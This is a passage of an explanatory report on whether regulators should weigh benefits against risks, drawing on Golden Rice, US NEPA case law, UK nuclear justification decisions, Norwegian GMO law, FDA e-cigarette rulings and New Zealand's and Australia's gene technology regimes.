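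The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by going a decade without Golden Rice. They started from the pessimistic scenario in an earlier study of India, in which the rice would save about 204,000 DALYs a year. They assumed that farmers would adopt it gradually and discounted future benefits at 3 percent a year. On these assumptions, introducing the rice in 2002 would have saved 5.57 million DALYs, while introducing it in 2012 would have saved 4.14 million. Without discounting, the difference is 2.0 million. The estimate measures the loss from a ten-year delay, whether or not regulation caused it.

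To connect the delay to politics, Wesseler and Zilberman used a real-option model, which puts a value on waiting for information. Let N be the value of the crop to India after ordinary costs, and G an extra cost that the government fears, perhaps from public opposition. Approving at once is worth N − G. Waiting lets the government find out whether the fear is justified, and is worth qNh/(μ + h), where q is the chance that it is not, h is the yearly rate at which the answer might arrive and μ is the discount rate. Approving at once is therefore better only if

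G < N × (μ + (1 − q)h)/(μ + h).

They put N at $2.76 billion, valuing a life-year at just $500. They set q at a half and h at 0.1, which means the answer takes ten years on average. The threshold is then $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over the decade. A government that preferred to wait must have feared a cost at least that large, and the two economists treat the figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

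The obvious objection is that there was nothing to approve. *Disembedding grain* (Stone and Glover, 2016) reports that the Golden Rice seeds that reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in January 2001 were of a type commonly grown in the United States, so breeders had to cross the trait into types that suit Asian fields. More than 14 years later, the best versions still yielded less than otherwise identical rice without the trait. Nobody had submitted them to regulators, according to Stone's *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth*. As late as 2017, the institute listed developing varieties suitable for Asia among the work still to do, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

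In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied that regulation had also slowed the breeding. Each insertion of the new genes, called an event, needs its own expensive approval. So breeders developed a few events one after another, although testing many at once would have made success more likely.

That is plausible, but the 1.4 million figure then measures the loss from having any special rules for genetically modified crops, assuming that breeders without those rules would have finished by 2002. Nobody can check that assumption. With the same discounting, the loss by 2012 would be about 660,000 life-years if breeders had needed until 2007, and zero if they had needed until 2012.

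The benefit of Golden Rice also depends on how much vitamin A deficiency would remain without it. In the Philippines, the deficiency among children fell from 40.1 percent in 2003 to 15.2 percent in 2008 through food fortification, supplements and nutrition education. Wesseler and Zilberman chose India partly because they expected the problem to last longer there. It was also uncertain how well the rice would work in the children who need it, because the body needs fat to absorb the vitamin and the children in the best-known feeding study ate balanced meals with plenty of fat. The journal retracted that study in 2015 over breaches of research ethics.

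The Philippines finally approved Golden Rice for growing and eating in 2021. Three years later its Court of Appeals ordered a halt after farmers and scientists petitioned against the crop, according to *Genetically Modified and Gene-Edited Organisms*.

In a case from China, the crop's readiness was not in question. Bt rice, which carries bacterial genetic material that protects it from caterpillars, received Chinese biosafety certificates in 2009, but for political reasons the government had still not let farmers grow it commercially by 2019. *The Cost of Postponement of Bt Rice Commercialization in China* (Jin, Drabik and colleagues, 2019) estimates the loss at $12 billion a year, including the harm from pesticides that farmers would otherwise have used less. Both Bt rice and Golden Rice in the Philippines had already passed their safety reviews, so asking reviewers to weigh benefits would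 not have removed the obstacles to either crop. A published estimate of the benefits might, however, have made it more embarrassing for politicians to hold Bt rice back.

### What US environmental review requires

American judges and officials have argued for more than fifty years about whether an environmental review should weigh benefits. NEPA, the 1969 act that began environmental impact assessment, applies when a federal agency builds, funds or permits something. Before a major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment", the agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement. Smith (2012), in *The Good, the Bad and the Significant*, gives the five topics in the original text:

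- the environmental impact of the action
- any adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid
- alternatives
- how short-term uses of the environment relate to its long-term productivity
- any irreversible commitments of resources

The list does not include economic benefits. NEPA's review still differs from the risk-only review in TSCA, because NEPA sets no level of harm at which the agency must stop.

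Most federal actions never need a full environmental impact statement. Agencies exclude categories of routine actions, and for others they can write a shorter environmental assessment if they conclude there will be no significant impact. According to 2003 figures cited by Smith, a full statement typically cost $250,000 to $2 million and took one to six years, while an assessment cost $5,000 to $200,000 and took at most 18 months.

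The first important ruling on NEPA was *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which opponents challenged the commission's rules for considering the environment when it licensed nuclear plants. Judge Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the act requires "a case-by-case balancing judgment". Agencies had to weigh each project's economic and technical benefits against its environmental costs, and sometimes they would have to change or abandon the project.

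Anderson (1973), in *NEPA and Federal Decision Making*, doubted that this would achieve much. Wright had not explained how to compare electricity with fish, or how much weight to give either. Anderson expected agencies to settle doubtful cases in favour of the job Congress had originally given them, so a dam-building agency would document its decisions better but go on building dams. He thought formal cost-benefit analysis would be just as easy to manipulate.

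Courts also disagreed about where the weighing should appear. One trial court wanted the impact statement to include a project's claimed economic benefits along with opponents' criticisms of them, and another found no requirement for any cost-benefit analysis. Anderson preferred to keep the statement a "one-sided inquiry" into environmental effects. He argued that engineers and economists dominated the agencies, and that if they could make the case for a project in the statement, their arguments would crowd out the environmental analysis.

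The Supreme Court then greatly weakened Wright's reading. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), it described the duties that NEPA places on agencies as essentially procedural. In *Strycker's Bay* (1980), it reversed a lower court that had told the federal housing department to give environmental factors decisive weight in choosing a site for low-income housing in Manhattan. The Court held that once an agency has considered the environmental consequences, judges cannot substitute their own view of the right choice. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), it explained that the act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. Agencies may still weigh benefits against environmental harms, and other statutes often require it, but no one can use NEPA to force them to strike a good balance.

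### When the only large effects are good

NEPA refers to actions that "significantly" affect the environment but does not specify whether the effect has to be bad. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued regulations for all federal agencies under which an effect could be significant even if the agency thought it beneficial on balance. So lawyers began to argue about whether a project with only good effects needs a full environmental impact statement.

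*Proposed Revisions to Improve and Modernize CEQ's NEPA Regulations* (Wood, 2019) describes how requiring agencies to review benefits could go wrong. Lance Wood is a senior lawyer at the Army Corps of Engineers, which lost two of the main cases, though he was giving his personal view. The Corps finished its environmental impact statement for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1971, then asked a panel of outside scientists how to make the canal better for the environment and adopted many of their ideas. Opponents didn't object to the improvements, but sued because the Corps hadn't written a supplementary statement about them. In 1981 the Fifth Circuit sided with the opponents and told the trial court to halt construction, because it held that NEPA covers all significant effects, not just adverse ones. Two years later the Eleventh Circuit required a supplement for some environmentally friendly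 reservoirs that the Corps wanted to add to a lake project in Georgia.

Other appeals courts leaned the other way. In 1995 the Sixth Circuit considered a reservoir that would give the town of Tracy City, Tennessee, a clean and reliable water supply. It held that a large benefit alone did not require a full environmental impact statement. Smith thinks the courts were not really split. She found more than 30 federal cases since 1972 that touched on beneficial effects, and concluded that only the Tennessee case directly decided the question. She reads the rulings against the Corps as concerning supplements to existing statements, for projects that might also do harm. But Wood reads the Georgia ruling as resting on the benefits alone.

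Even if Smith is right, the Fifth Circuit's language was broad enough to worry any agency lawyer. If improving a design after finishing the paperwork might force an agency to stop work for a year, the agency has a reason to leave the design alone. Reviewers who weigh benefits treat them as a reason to approve a project, but here a benefit became a reason for more procedure.

In 2024 the Council rewrote its regulations so that only significant adverse effects would require a full statement. The change lasted less than a year. An appeals court concluded in November 2024 that the Council had never had the power to issue binding regulations, and in February 2025 the Trump administration withdrew all of them, effective that April. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and the act still does not settle whether beneficial effects alone can require a full statement.

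### The harm of not building

Judges noticed early that NEPA could delay measures that protect the environment. In 1973 cement companies challenged EPA's new air pollution standards because the agency had not written an impact statement. The appeals court in Washington exempted EPA, and Congress soon exempted everything the agency does under the Clean Air Act. Hudson (2023) describes this in *The National Environmental Policy Act* as a pragmatic way to stop opponents of pollution rules from delaying them forever.

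Agencies that build things got no such exemption. But in 2023, as part of a deal on the federal debt limit, Congress changed what a full environmental impact statement must cover. Agencies must now analyse any negative environmental impacts of not going ahead with a project. If a transmission line would let wind farms replace coal plants, the statement should cover the pollution that will continue without the line. The law therefore recognises that inaction can harm the environment, but the clause does not cover other harms, such as higher electricity prices. Congress also set page limits and a two-year deadline for the statements.

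The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the line after writing a statement of more than 3,600 pages, judging that the transport and economic benefits outweighed the environmental harm. A lower court faulted the Board for not adequately examining the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway. The majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told courts to defer to agencies on how far an analysis should reach.

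In that case, the Board weighed the benefits and harms under railway law. But the ruling leaves an imbalance, because the Board did not have to study the damage from producing and refining the oil, even though the economic case for the railway depends on moving it. A review that weighs both benefits and harms can still reach the wrong conclusion if it traces the benefits further than the harms.

### The defenders' reply

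Defenders of NEPA think it was never meant to weigh benefits, because agencies notice them without help. An agency proposes a dam because it wants the water or the power, and each full environmental impact statement already includes the project's purpose and need, a requirement Congress wrote into the act in 2023. Senator Henry Jackson, one of the main sponsors in 1969, thought agencies neglected the environment because they lacked information and expertise about it, and the statement was supposed to fill that gap. Legal Planet's *What are the benefits of NEPA?* adds that the act applies to new kinds of harm that no other law yet covers, which matters more now that Congress seldom updates environmental law.

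Hudson also thinks the critics exaggerate the burden, since full statements make up less than 1 percent of NEPA reviews. But they are rare partly because people work hard to avoid them. Wood reports that the Corps issues permits for about 56,000 projects a year and writes five to ten full statements. Developers reduce the damage to wetlands, or restore other wetlands in compensation, so that the Corps can find no significant impact. That is good for wetlands, but a hospital faces as much pressure as a golf course, whatever the value of the project. Legal Planet also describes the act as a blanket incentive to avoid large environmental impacts "regardless of the benefits".

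The reply about purpose and need correctly explains why an agency will not overlook the benefits of its own dam, but it does not show that those benefits are real. The agency writes that part of the statement itself, often relying on the developer when the project is private, and the act requires only a brief summary. No independent reviewer checks whether the dam will deliver the water, or whether a cheaper one would, so an inflated claim of benefit can get through a NEPA review as easily as a true one. California's counterpart to NEPA at least makes officials explain in writing why the benefits of a harmful project override the damage. People who care about the environment have as much reason as developers to want claims of benefit checked.

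Legal Planet would keep the act but revise how it applies to individual projects that benefit the environment overall. But identifying those projects requires someone to assess both their benefits and their harms.

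## The case for requiring a proven benefit first

In some countries, officials who review radiation, genetically modified organisms and tobacco already have to examine claims of benefit, and their rules are stricter than simply weighing benefits against risks. The rules are based on the idea that anyone who exposes other people to a new risk owes them a reason, so even a tiny risk is unacceptable if it brings no benefit.

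From the 1920s to the 1950s, many shoe shops had X-ray machines that showed customers the bones of their feet inside new shoes. A single fitting probably harmed almost no one, so a review that considered only risk and set a generous limit might have approved the machines. But the machines were hardly needed, because a shop assistant could check the fit with a thumb, and the staff who stood beside a machine all day got nothing in return for the radiation.

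### Why a small risk still needs a reason

Radiation regulators assume, as toxicologists do about carcinogens, that no dose is completely safe. The UK government's *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, about a proposed nuclear reactor, treats any exposure as something that could slightly raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Any dose limit therefore permits some harm, and the people who bear it can ask what benefit justifies it.

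Small risks also add up. If a thousand products each gave everybody a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer, each might pass a strict risk threshold, but together they would give people a chance of about 1 in 1,000. If 900 of the products had no use, refusing them would remove nine-tenths of the risk without losing any benefit. A cap on total exposure would also limit the combined risk, and radiation law has one. Britain limits a member of the public to a radiation dose of 1 millisievert a year from artificial sources, not counting medical treatment, and limits the dose from a new nuclear site to 0.3. Nobody adds up a person's exposure to all industrial chemicals. The argument for requiring a benefit is therefore stronger for chemicals. Such requirements are rare there, although the European Union has something close to one for its most hazardous substances.

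Estimates of harm can also be badly wrong. A product that reviewers expect to cause one death in ten years might cause ten a year. Approving it may still have been right if it was useful enough, but not if it was useless.

Waiting for proof can lead to more deaths, though, when a benefit is possible but unproven. Suppose a product causes 5 deaths a year and has a 30 percent chance of preventing 50 a year. A reviewer who weighs best estimates would approve it, since its expected benefit is 15 lives a year, for an expected net gain of 10. A reviewer who requires proof of benefit would refuse it until the developer had run a trial.

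If the trial takes three years, the delay leads to an expected 30 deaths. After that, the product goes on sale only if it works, and then it saves a net 45 lives a year. It has a 30 percent chance of working, so the average gain is 13.5 lives a year instead of 10. At 3.5 extra lives a year, the trial takes almost nine years to make up for the delay. The benefit requirement does better if the product would otherwise have stayed on sale for decades, and worse if something better would soon have replaced it. It also does worse if the developer would have run the trial anyway with the product on sale, but few companies want to pay for a trial that might end their sales.

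### Radiation: benefits before limits

ICRP's benefit requirement, which it calls justification, is that a decision "should do more good than harm". Dose limits come afterwards, so a use that does no good fails even if it keeps every dose below the limit. ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification* (2023) describes a task group that is still trying to clarify what doing more good than harm means today and on what basis to judge it.

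Britain put the principle into law in *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*. A type of practice is justified if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the harm it may do to health, and nobody may start a new type until a minister has found it justified. The decision-maker must be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. Practices that were lawfully under way before February 2018 can continue unless a minister finds them unjustified, so new practices face a harder test than existing ones, as new chemicals do in the United States.

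In March 2026 Rolls-Royce's small modular reactor became the fourth reactor design to pass. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, had applied in July 2024. The environment secretary made the decision because the energy department promotes nuclear power. The association argued that the reactor would provide reliable low-carbon electricity and bring wider economic benefits. The UK government agreed and weighed these benefits against a small health risk. It expects the most exposed members of the public to receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year, compared with the 2.6 that an average person already receives, mostly from natural sources. It also cited a 2017 estimate that a large accident could cost tens of billions of pounds, but judged the risk of one to be low.

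This is thin proof of a benefit, because it is hard to know how much good a power station does without knowing what its power will cost. The government acknowledged that nobody could yet give a precise cost for the reactor's electricity. When the House of Lords debated the decision in July 2026, Lord Roborough asked how that cost would compare with that of other sources. Westminster Brief's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records the minister's reply that the assessment had covered economic factors, but that other government decisions would deal with cost effectiveness.

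It is also unclear what the reactors would replace. A reactor cuts carbon emissions a lot if it replaces gas plants but hardly at all if it replaces wind farms, because nuclear and renewable power have similar lifetime emissions. Lady Grender asked in the same debate how the government would stop the reactors from slowing down renewables and storage, and the minister replied that renewable energy was a priority and the country needed a mix.

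The government was not a neutral judge of the reactor's merits either. It had awarded the design a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and a state-owned company had since chosen Rolls-Royce SMR as its preferred partner for the country's first small reactors. Officials had planned a second public consultation, on the proposed decision, but dropped it because they thought the evidence was already clear.

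### Whether Britain needs a separate test

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, which the government commissioned, called the justification process duplicative because safety inspectors and planners went over the same issues later in more detail. It said justification could add up to two years of work and cost the environment department about £750,000 per application, and the developer up to the same amount. Most countries with nuclear power, including France and the United States, manage without a separate process. The maker of a new CT scanner does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. The taskforce wanted the law to treat a reactor as justified once it had planning permission or a site licence, or had completed the second stage of the regulators' design assessment.

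The taskforce is right that the test does little to separate good designs from bad ones. Four designs have passed, and none appears to have failed. The taskforce said the decisions were often high-level summaries of the benefits of nuclear power, padded out with boilerplate.

But the later stages hardly examine benefits. Inspectors who issue a site licence look at safety. Planning policy presumes that the need for low-carbon energy will outweigh a project's remaining harms in all but the most exceptional cases. If planning permission or a licence counted as justification, each reactor's benefit would be assumed. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) had already objected that one purpose of justification is to test the claims people make for nuclear power.

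The savings are also easy to overstate. A cost of £1.5 million is tiny compared with the price of a reactor, and the delay matters only if it holds up other work. Under official guidance, developers should apply early, before they have spent much, and the first small reactors are not due to supply the grid until the mid-2030s.

The taskforce also proposed a single ruling covering all light water reactors, which include all four designs. The UK government preferred this approach, and in March 2026 it promised to work with its nuclear company on an application for such a ruling within six months, and to consider legislation only if that failed. Light water reactors offer much the same benefits and differ mainly in their engineering, which inspectors examine anyway, so one careful assessment could replace several perfunctory ones. However, the taskforce thought that documents from 2009 would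 be enough, although wind power has become much cheaper since then. Under the 2004 regulations a minister can later find an existing practice unjustified, but only if someone thinks to review it.

### Norway: benefit to society, sustainability and ethics

Norway judges genetically modified organisms on more than health and money. The stated purpose of its *Gene Technology Act* (1993) is to ensure that people produce and use these organisms in an ethically justifiable and socially acceptable way, consistent with sustainable development and without harming health or the environment. Officials may approve a release into the environment only if there is no risk of adverse effects, and they must also give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development.

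The applicant has to supply much of the evidence. For example, the Norwegian Environment Agency's *Required documentation* tells makers of medicines that contain genetically modified viruses to include an assessment of ethics, sustainability and benefit to society. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, an independent, government-appointed group of experts, then advises the environment ministry on whether to approve an application. New Zealand also expects developers of new organisms to show benefits, but few other countries do.

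The Norwegian rule is hard to interpret. Taken literally, "no risk" would rule out nearly everything, and officials would seldom get as far as considering the benefits. Neither the preparatory documents nor the political debate settles whether a harmless organism must also be useful to be approved, or whether a useful organism can be approved despite a slight risk. Either rule would be defensible, but applicants need to know which one applies.

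In 2012 Norway banned imports of GT73, an EU-authorised oilseed rape that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate. The main worry was that spilled seed would grow and spread, so a review of the risks alone could have led to the same decision.

The benefit clauses may matter more for the freedom they give Norway. As a member of the European Economic Area, Norway must generally implement EU directives, but Haugen explains in *Genetic Technology and Food Security* that the agreement leaves it some room to apply its own law on modified organisms. The Fridtjof Nansen Institute's *Competing Knowledge Claims and GMO Assessment by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board* (2007) describes growing agreement in Norway on rejecting applications while the EU was moving the other way, and notes that the clauses on sustainability and usefulness gave the authorities more scope to refuse. Supporters of a benefit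 requirement will welcome that scope, though critics will suspect that such vague criteria let officials refuse anything they already disliked.

Norwegians have argued about changing the law but not much about dropping these criteria. The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (2019) considered a system with different levels of approval for different kinds of organism. In 2023, members of a public committee that reported to the Norwegian government disagreed on several points about future regulation, but all supported assessing benefit, sustainability and ethics as part of the review of living modified organisms under the present act.

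### E-cigarettes: smokers who quit and teenagers who start

US tobacco law puts the burden of proof on the company. Under a 2009 act, the FDA must refuse a tobacco product introduced after February 15, 2007 unless its maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must consider the whole population, including how likely existing users are to quit and non-users are to start.

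Let Q be the number of smokers who give up cigarettes because of a new product, and S the number of people who take up nicotine because of it. If each smoker who quits gains g years of healthy life and each new user loses h, the product improves public health only if

Q × g > S × h.

If g were 5 and h were 1, a product could attract up to five new users for every smoker it helped. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are in dispute. The baseline also affects Q. Smokers can already switch to tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes, so the FDA wanted evidence that sweet flavours helped more smokers than tobacco flavour did. A smoker who switches to a mango-flavoured liquid doesn't count as a benefit if they would have switched to the tobacco-flavoured one anyway.

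Two companies, Triton and Vapetasia, applied to sell flavoured liquids for refillable e-cigarettes, and FDA refused. According to Constitutional Law Reporter (2025), the agency said that the companies had not provided a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or other robust evidence. The Network for Public Health Law's *FDA v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C* attributes the refusals to FDA's concern that flavours lead young people to start using nicotine and become addicted.

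The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had thrown out the asbestos ban in 1991, ruled that FDA had acted arbitrarily. On April 2, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside.

The justices were deciding whether FDA had treated the companies fairly, not whether flavoured e-cigarettes do more good than harm. The Washington Legal Foundation's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) presents the companies' argument that FDA told applicants they could leave out certain information and then refused them for leaving it out. The Court was not persuaded. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added, in an opinion reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, that the need for rigorous evidence that benefits outweigh risks "should have come as no surprise".

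One point went back to the lower court, which had to consider whether FDA's change of position on marketing plans was a harmless error. The agency had treated companies' plans for keeping the products away from teenagers as important, but it did not read the ones in this case. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it skipped them for efficiency because it had found similar plans inadequate before. A regulator that requires companies to prove their case should at least read their evidence.

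The tobacco standard also shows how a benefit requirement can protect a worse product. Cigarettes that were on sale by the 2007 date can stay on sale without their makers proving anything, although smoking them is far more dangerous than vaping. If a refused flavour would have helped some smokers switch, they may go on smoking. FDA can reply that it had good evidence that flavours attract teenagers and little evidence that they help adults more than tobacco flavour does. That is a reasonable basis for refusing, but small companies can seldom afford a large trial, so some flavours that would have passed will never be tested in one.

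### Who decides what is worth having

A benefit requirement makes officials decide what other people's pleasures are worth. Florists in some countries sell carnations engineered to be purple. An official applying Norway's act has to consider what they do for society, and it is not obvious why an official would know. People also like perfume and fireworks, but it would be hard to prove that either benefits society.

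Economists would avoid this problem by counting whatever buyers are willing to pay as a benefit. The carnation then has a benefit because somebody wants it. But almost every product that sells has a benefit by that measure, so the benefit requirement becomes an ordinary weighing of benefits against risks. Customers enjoyed seeing their feet in the shoe-shop X-ray. A regulator who refuses the machine as useless has to say that this enjoyment doesn't count, or that customers would not have wanted the machine had they understood the risk.

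The usual reply is that asking a seller to justify a product is not paternalism when it is done on behalf of people who did not choose the risk. A warning is often enough when an informed adult both benefits from a product and bears its risk. ICRPaedia, ICRP's online guide, lists people's ability to make their own informed decisions among the ethical ideas behind radiation protection. But the shop assistant beside the shoe-fitting X-ray machine was not buying shoes, and people who live near a reactor may not want one there.

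This reply is strong for a reactor, and for oilseed rape that could spread into a neighbour's field, but weak for a carnation in a vase. For e-cigarettes, it applies much better to teenagers than to adult smokers, since teenagers are bad at judging how hard it will be to stop. The government could protect teenagers more directly by enforcing the ban on sales to minors, and flavours would matter much less if that ban worked well.

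People do not choose the risks of a refusal either. If blocking a reactor means burning more gas, the people who live near the gas plant breathe its fumes without having agreed to it. A lack of consent therefore doesn't always favour refusing, and somebody has to compare the risks to the two groups. Refusing a useless product leaves nobody worse off, which is why the demand for a reason is convincing in the shoe shop. It is less convincing when a product has a good chance of being useful but nobody has proved it yet.

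Some benefits are also impossible to prove in advance. When physicists built the first laser in 1960, people joked that it was a solution looking for a problem, and nobody could have shown a regulator that lasers would one day read barcodes and repair eyes. Regulators can reduce this difficulty by exempting research, or by letting volunteers who understand the risk try a product before the developer has to prove that its benefits justify exposing anyone else to it.

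## Whether counting benefits makes approval easier or harder

Supporters of weighing benefits mostly expect it to get more technology approved, and critics often oppose it because they expect the same. Comparing New Zealand and Australia gives some reason to doubt that expectation. New Zealand's law on genetically modified organisms has required reviewers to consider benefits since the 1990s, while Australia's regulator looks only at risks, yet Australia has approved far more of these organisms for general use.

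### The two laws

New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 covers dangerous chemicals and any organism new to the country, including genetically modified ones. Anyone who wants to import, field-test or release such an organism needs approval from the country's Environmental Protection Authority.

*Reform of Gene Technology Regulation* (2024), an impact statement by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment for ministers, sets out the tests for releasing an organism. The Authority must refuse if the organism is likely to fail any of the act's minimum standards, for example by displacing a native species or significantly harming people's health. It must also refuse if it lacks the information to assess the harm, or if the adverse effects outweigh the positive ones. Throughout, it must take a precautionary approach and consider a list of matters that includes public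 health, the relationship of Māori with native plants and animals, and the economic benefits and costs of using the organism. An organism that is likely to fail a minimum standard must therefore be refused whatever its benefits, and one that meets the standards must still be refused if its benefits are smaller than its adverse effects.

Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 lets one official, the Gene Technology Regulator, license the release of a genetically modified organism if the risks to people's health and the environment are manageable. The regulator does not consider whether a crop will make money for the farmers who plant it or cost their neighbours money. State governments may still ban farmers from growing a licensed crop in order to protect the state's export markets.

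### The ministry's argument against a benefit test

The New Zealand ministry recommended assessing risks alone, as Australia does. Since 1998, when the act began to cover new organisms, officials had approved only three modified organisms for release without conditions, all for medical use and none for farming.

One of the ministry's complaints is that benefits are hard to prove before anyone has used a product. A harmless organism with a novel use may do badly simply because it is new. An applicant's workload should depend on how dangerous the product is, but it ends up depending partly on how unusual it is. Large firms can also pay for economic evidence more easily than university researchers can. The ministry also thought officials were badly placed to judge benefits, since a company that has spent its own money on a product presumably expects somebody to want it.

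A benefits test can keep products off the market even if officials never refuse one. Suppose a small company would earn $1 million from a modified grass if it won approval, and puts its chances at 60 percent, so it expects $600,000 on average. If the safety studies cost $400,000, it will apply. If it also has to pay $250,000 for an economic study, it won't, and its decision won't appear in the refusal statistics. A large company that can reuse the study in five countries would still apply.

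But the economic study might also improve the company's chances of approval. If good evidence of a benefit raised them from 60 to 90 percent, the company would expect $900,000 and spend $650,000, leaving it $50,000 better off than under the risk-only test. That may be why the ministry's industry advisers supported assessing benefits. Its technical advisers, who came from organisations that work with gene technology, wanted the regulator to assess only risk.

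The wording of the act also gives the ministry's argument only limited support. An organism passes the weighing test unless its adverse effects outweigh its positive ones, so if the harm is close to zero, almost any benefit is enough. MBIE wrote only that assessing benefits "can lead regulators to require" proof that the benefits outweigh the risks. Where this happens, the Authority could fix much of the problem by asking for less economic evidence when an organism is nearly harmless. The ministry also blamed consultations before an application, some of which take several years, but these could continue under a risk-only law.

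The impact statement is not a neutral test of the question either, because ministers had already promised to liberalise the law. They told officials not to consider amending the 1996 act and not to consult the public. The panel that checked the statement found that it only partly met the standard for informing ministers, and the ministry itself claimed moderate confidence.

The ministry estimated the effect of reform in one place. It assumed that the new law would double the rate at which New Zealand approved new cell and gene therapies, from one every four years to one every two. It estimated that each therapy would help 50 to 100 patients a year, who would each gain between 3.35 and 9.28 quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). At the Treasury's value of NZ$43,313 per life year, each therapy would be worth NZ$7.25 million to NZ$40.2 million a year. The calculation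 does not subtract the price of these treatments, which are among the most expensive in medicine. More importantly, the ministry based the assumed doubling only loosely on Australian approval rates for medical products. The estimate shows what faster approval might be worth, but it is not evidence that reform would speed up approval.

### Three releases in New Zealand, 22 in Australia

MBIE counted 22 modified organisms that Australia had approved for commercial release, compared with three in New Zealand. Nine of the 22 are types of cotton and eight are types of canola. New Zealand is too cold for cotton and grows little canola, so companies would have had almost no reason to apply there even if approval had been free. Without those two crops, Australia's count is five.

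Australia also has about five times as many people as New Zealand. A company that sells a medicine or a seed will usually apply first in the larger market, and may never apply in the smaller one. Australia has approved seven times as many organisms as New Zealand in total, but about 1.4 times as many per person. The ministry's count of three also leaves out products approved on narrower terms. The ministry found nine modified human medicines and two veterinary ones that officials had approved in some form.

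The gap for farm plants is more convincing. New Zealand earns much of its income from pasture, and its scientists have been working on modified plants, including some meant to help the environment, but they have had to do this in containment or overseas. More than 25 years after the act took effect, nobody has released any of these plants on New Zealand farms. Something about New Zealand is holding them back, though the benefit test is only one possible cause.

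Australia's numbers also overstate how easily a crop reaches the field. In 2003 its regulator licensed canola that tolerates weedkiller, having found the risks manageable. The main canola-growing states then banned farmers from planting it because they feared it would hurt their exports. New South Wales and Victoria did not lift their bans until 2008, and Tasmania still has one. The regulator had left out the economic question, and politicians decided it instead.

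### Other reasons for the low numbers

The ministry did not blame the benefit test alone. The act's stated purpose is to prevent or manage harm, nothing in it encourages officials to approve anything, and they must be cautious when the science is uncertain. Officials with those instructions might approve very little even if the law never mentioned economics.

The act also regulates according to the technique used. Plant breeders have long used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, and the act exempts those methods because people were using them before 1998. It covers newer and more precise gene editing even when the result is the same. In 2013 the Authority tried to exempt some gene-edited products as equivalent to older ones, but the High Court ruled that it had no power to add to the list of exemptions. The ministry thinks several such defeats made officials more conservative.

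That explains the lack of gene-edited plants well, but it explains much less of the difference from Australia. Australia also regulates by technique, and in 2019 it exempted only the simplest kind of gene editing. Most of its approved cotton and canola contains genes from other species, and both countries regulate such crops.

Local councils in New Zealand can restrict modified organisms even after the Authority has approved them. In a 2020 industry survey, biotechnology companies ranked access to capital above the rules as a constraint. The rules came second among the constraints on research and third among those on selling products. Profits are small in a small country, and the ministry gives this as a reason why companies find the paperwork for medicines hard to justify.

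New Zealand markets its food abroad as coming from a country without genetically modified crops, so a farmer who planted one might lose buyers even if the Authority had approved it. Public opinion in New Zealand is mixed. A 2024 survey cited by MBIE found that 34 percent of respondents generally supported gene technology and 29 percent wanted to keep it out of food production completely. In a 2021 Australian survey, 44 percent supported using modified organisms in crops and food. The questions differed, so the surveys are weak evidence that Australians are more supportive.

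New Zealanders already eat imported food made from modified crops, including soy and corn, so they seem to object more to growing the crops than to eating them. Foreign buyers may also become less strict about modified crops. Science Media Centre's *genetic technology* notes that in June 2026 the European Parliament passed rules to permit gene-edited plants that contain no foreign DNA. That would help a New Zealand farmer growing gene-edited grass more than one growing grass with a gene from another species.

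### What opponents of the reform say

New Zealand's government turned the ministry's advice into the Gene Technology Bill, which it introduced in late 2024. According to the government, the bill would require no active monitoring of very low-risk activities, only notification of low-risk ones, and a licence after a case-by-case assessment for the rest. The regulator would also have to authorise any medicine that at least two recognised overseas regulators had approved.

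Organic growers have the most to lose. *Political parties negotiate on controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (Steele, 2026) quotes Scott Lawson, an organic farmer in Hawke's Bay, as saying that once someone released a modified organism there would be "no containment, no co-existence". If pollen or seed from a modified plant reaches an organic farm, the farmer may lose certification and the higher price that goes with it, even if the plant is safe to eat and doesn't affect wildlife.

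The 1996 act tells officials to consider economic costs as well as economic benefits. In an invented example, a modified ryegrass earns dairy farmers an extra $50 million a year but costs other farmers $70 million a year in testing, separate storage and lost sales. A regulator that considered only risks would approve the ryegrass if it was safe, leaving the country $20 million a year worse off. Officials who applied the 1996 act could refuse it, so the rule that the ministry sees as a burden on applicants would protect the other farmers.

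New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade had a similar worry and wanted the new regulator to consider risks to exports. MBIE rejected this, partly because it would require a speculative economic judgement and give opponents another way to block applications. It also objected that looking only at the threats to existing producers would ignore the opportunities from innovation. This is a fair point, which people also make when arguing for weighing benefits elsewhere, but it is as good a reason to count both the threats and the opportunities as to count neither.

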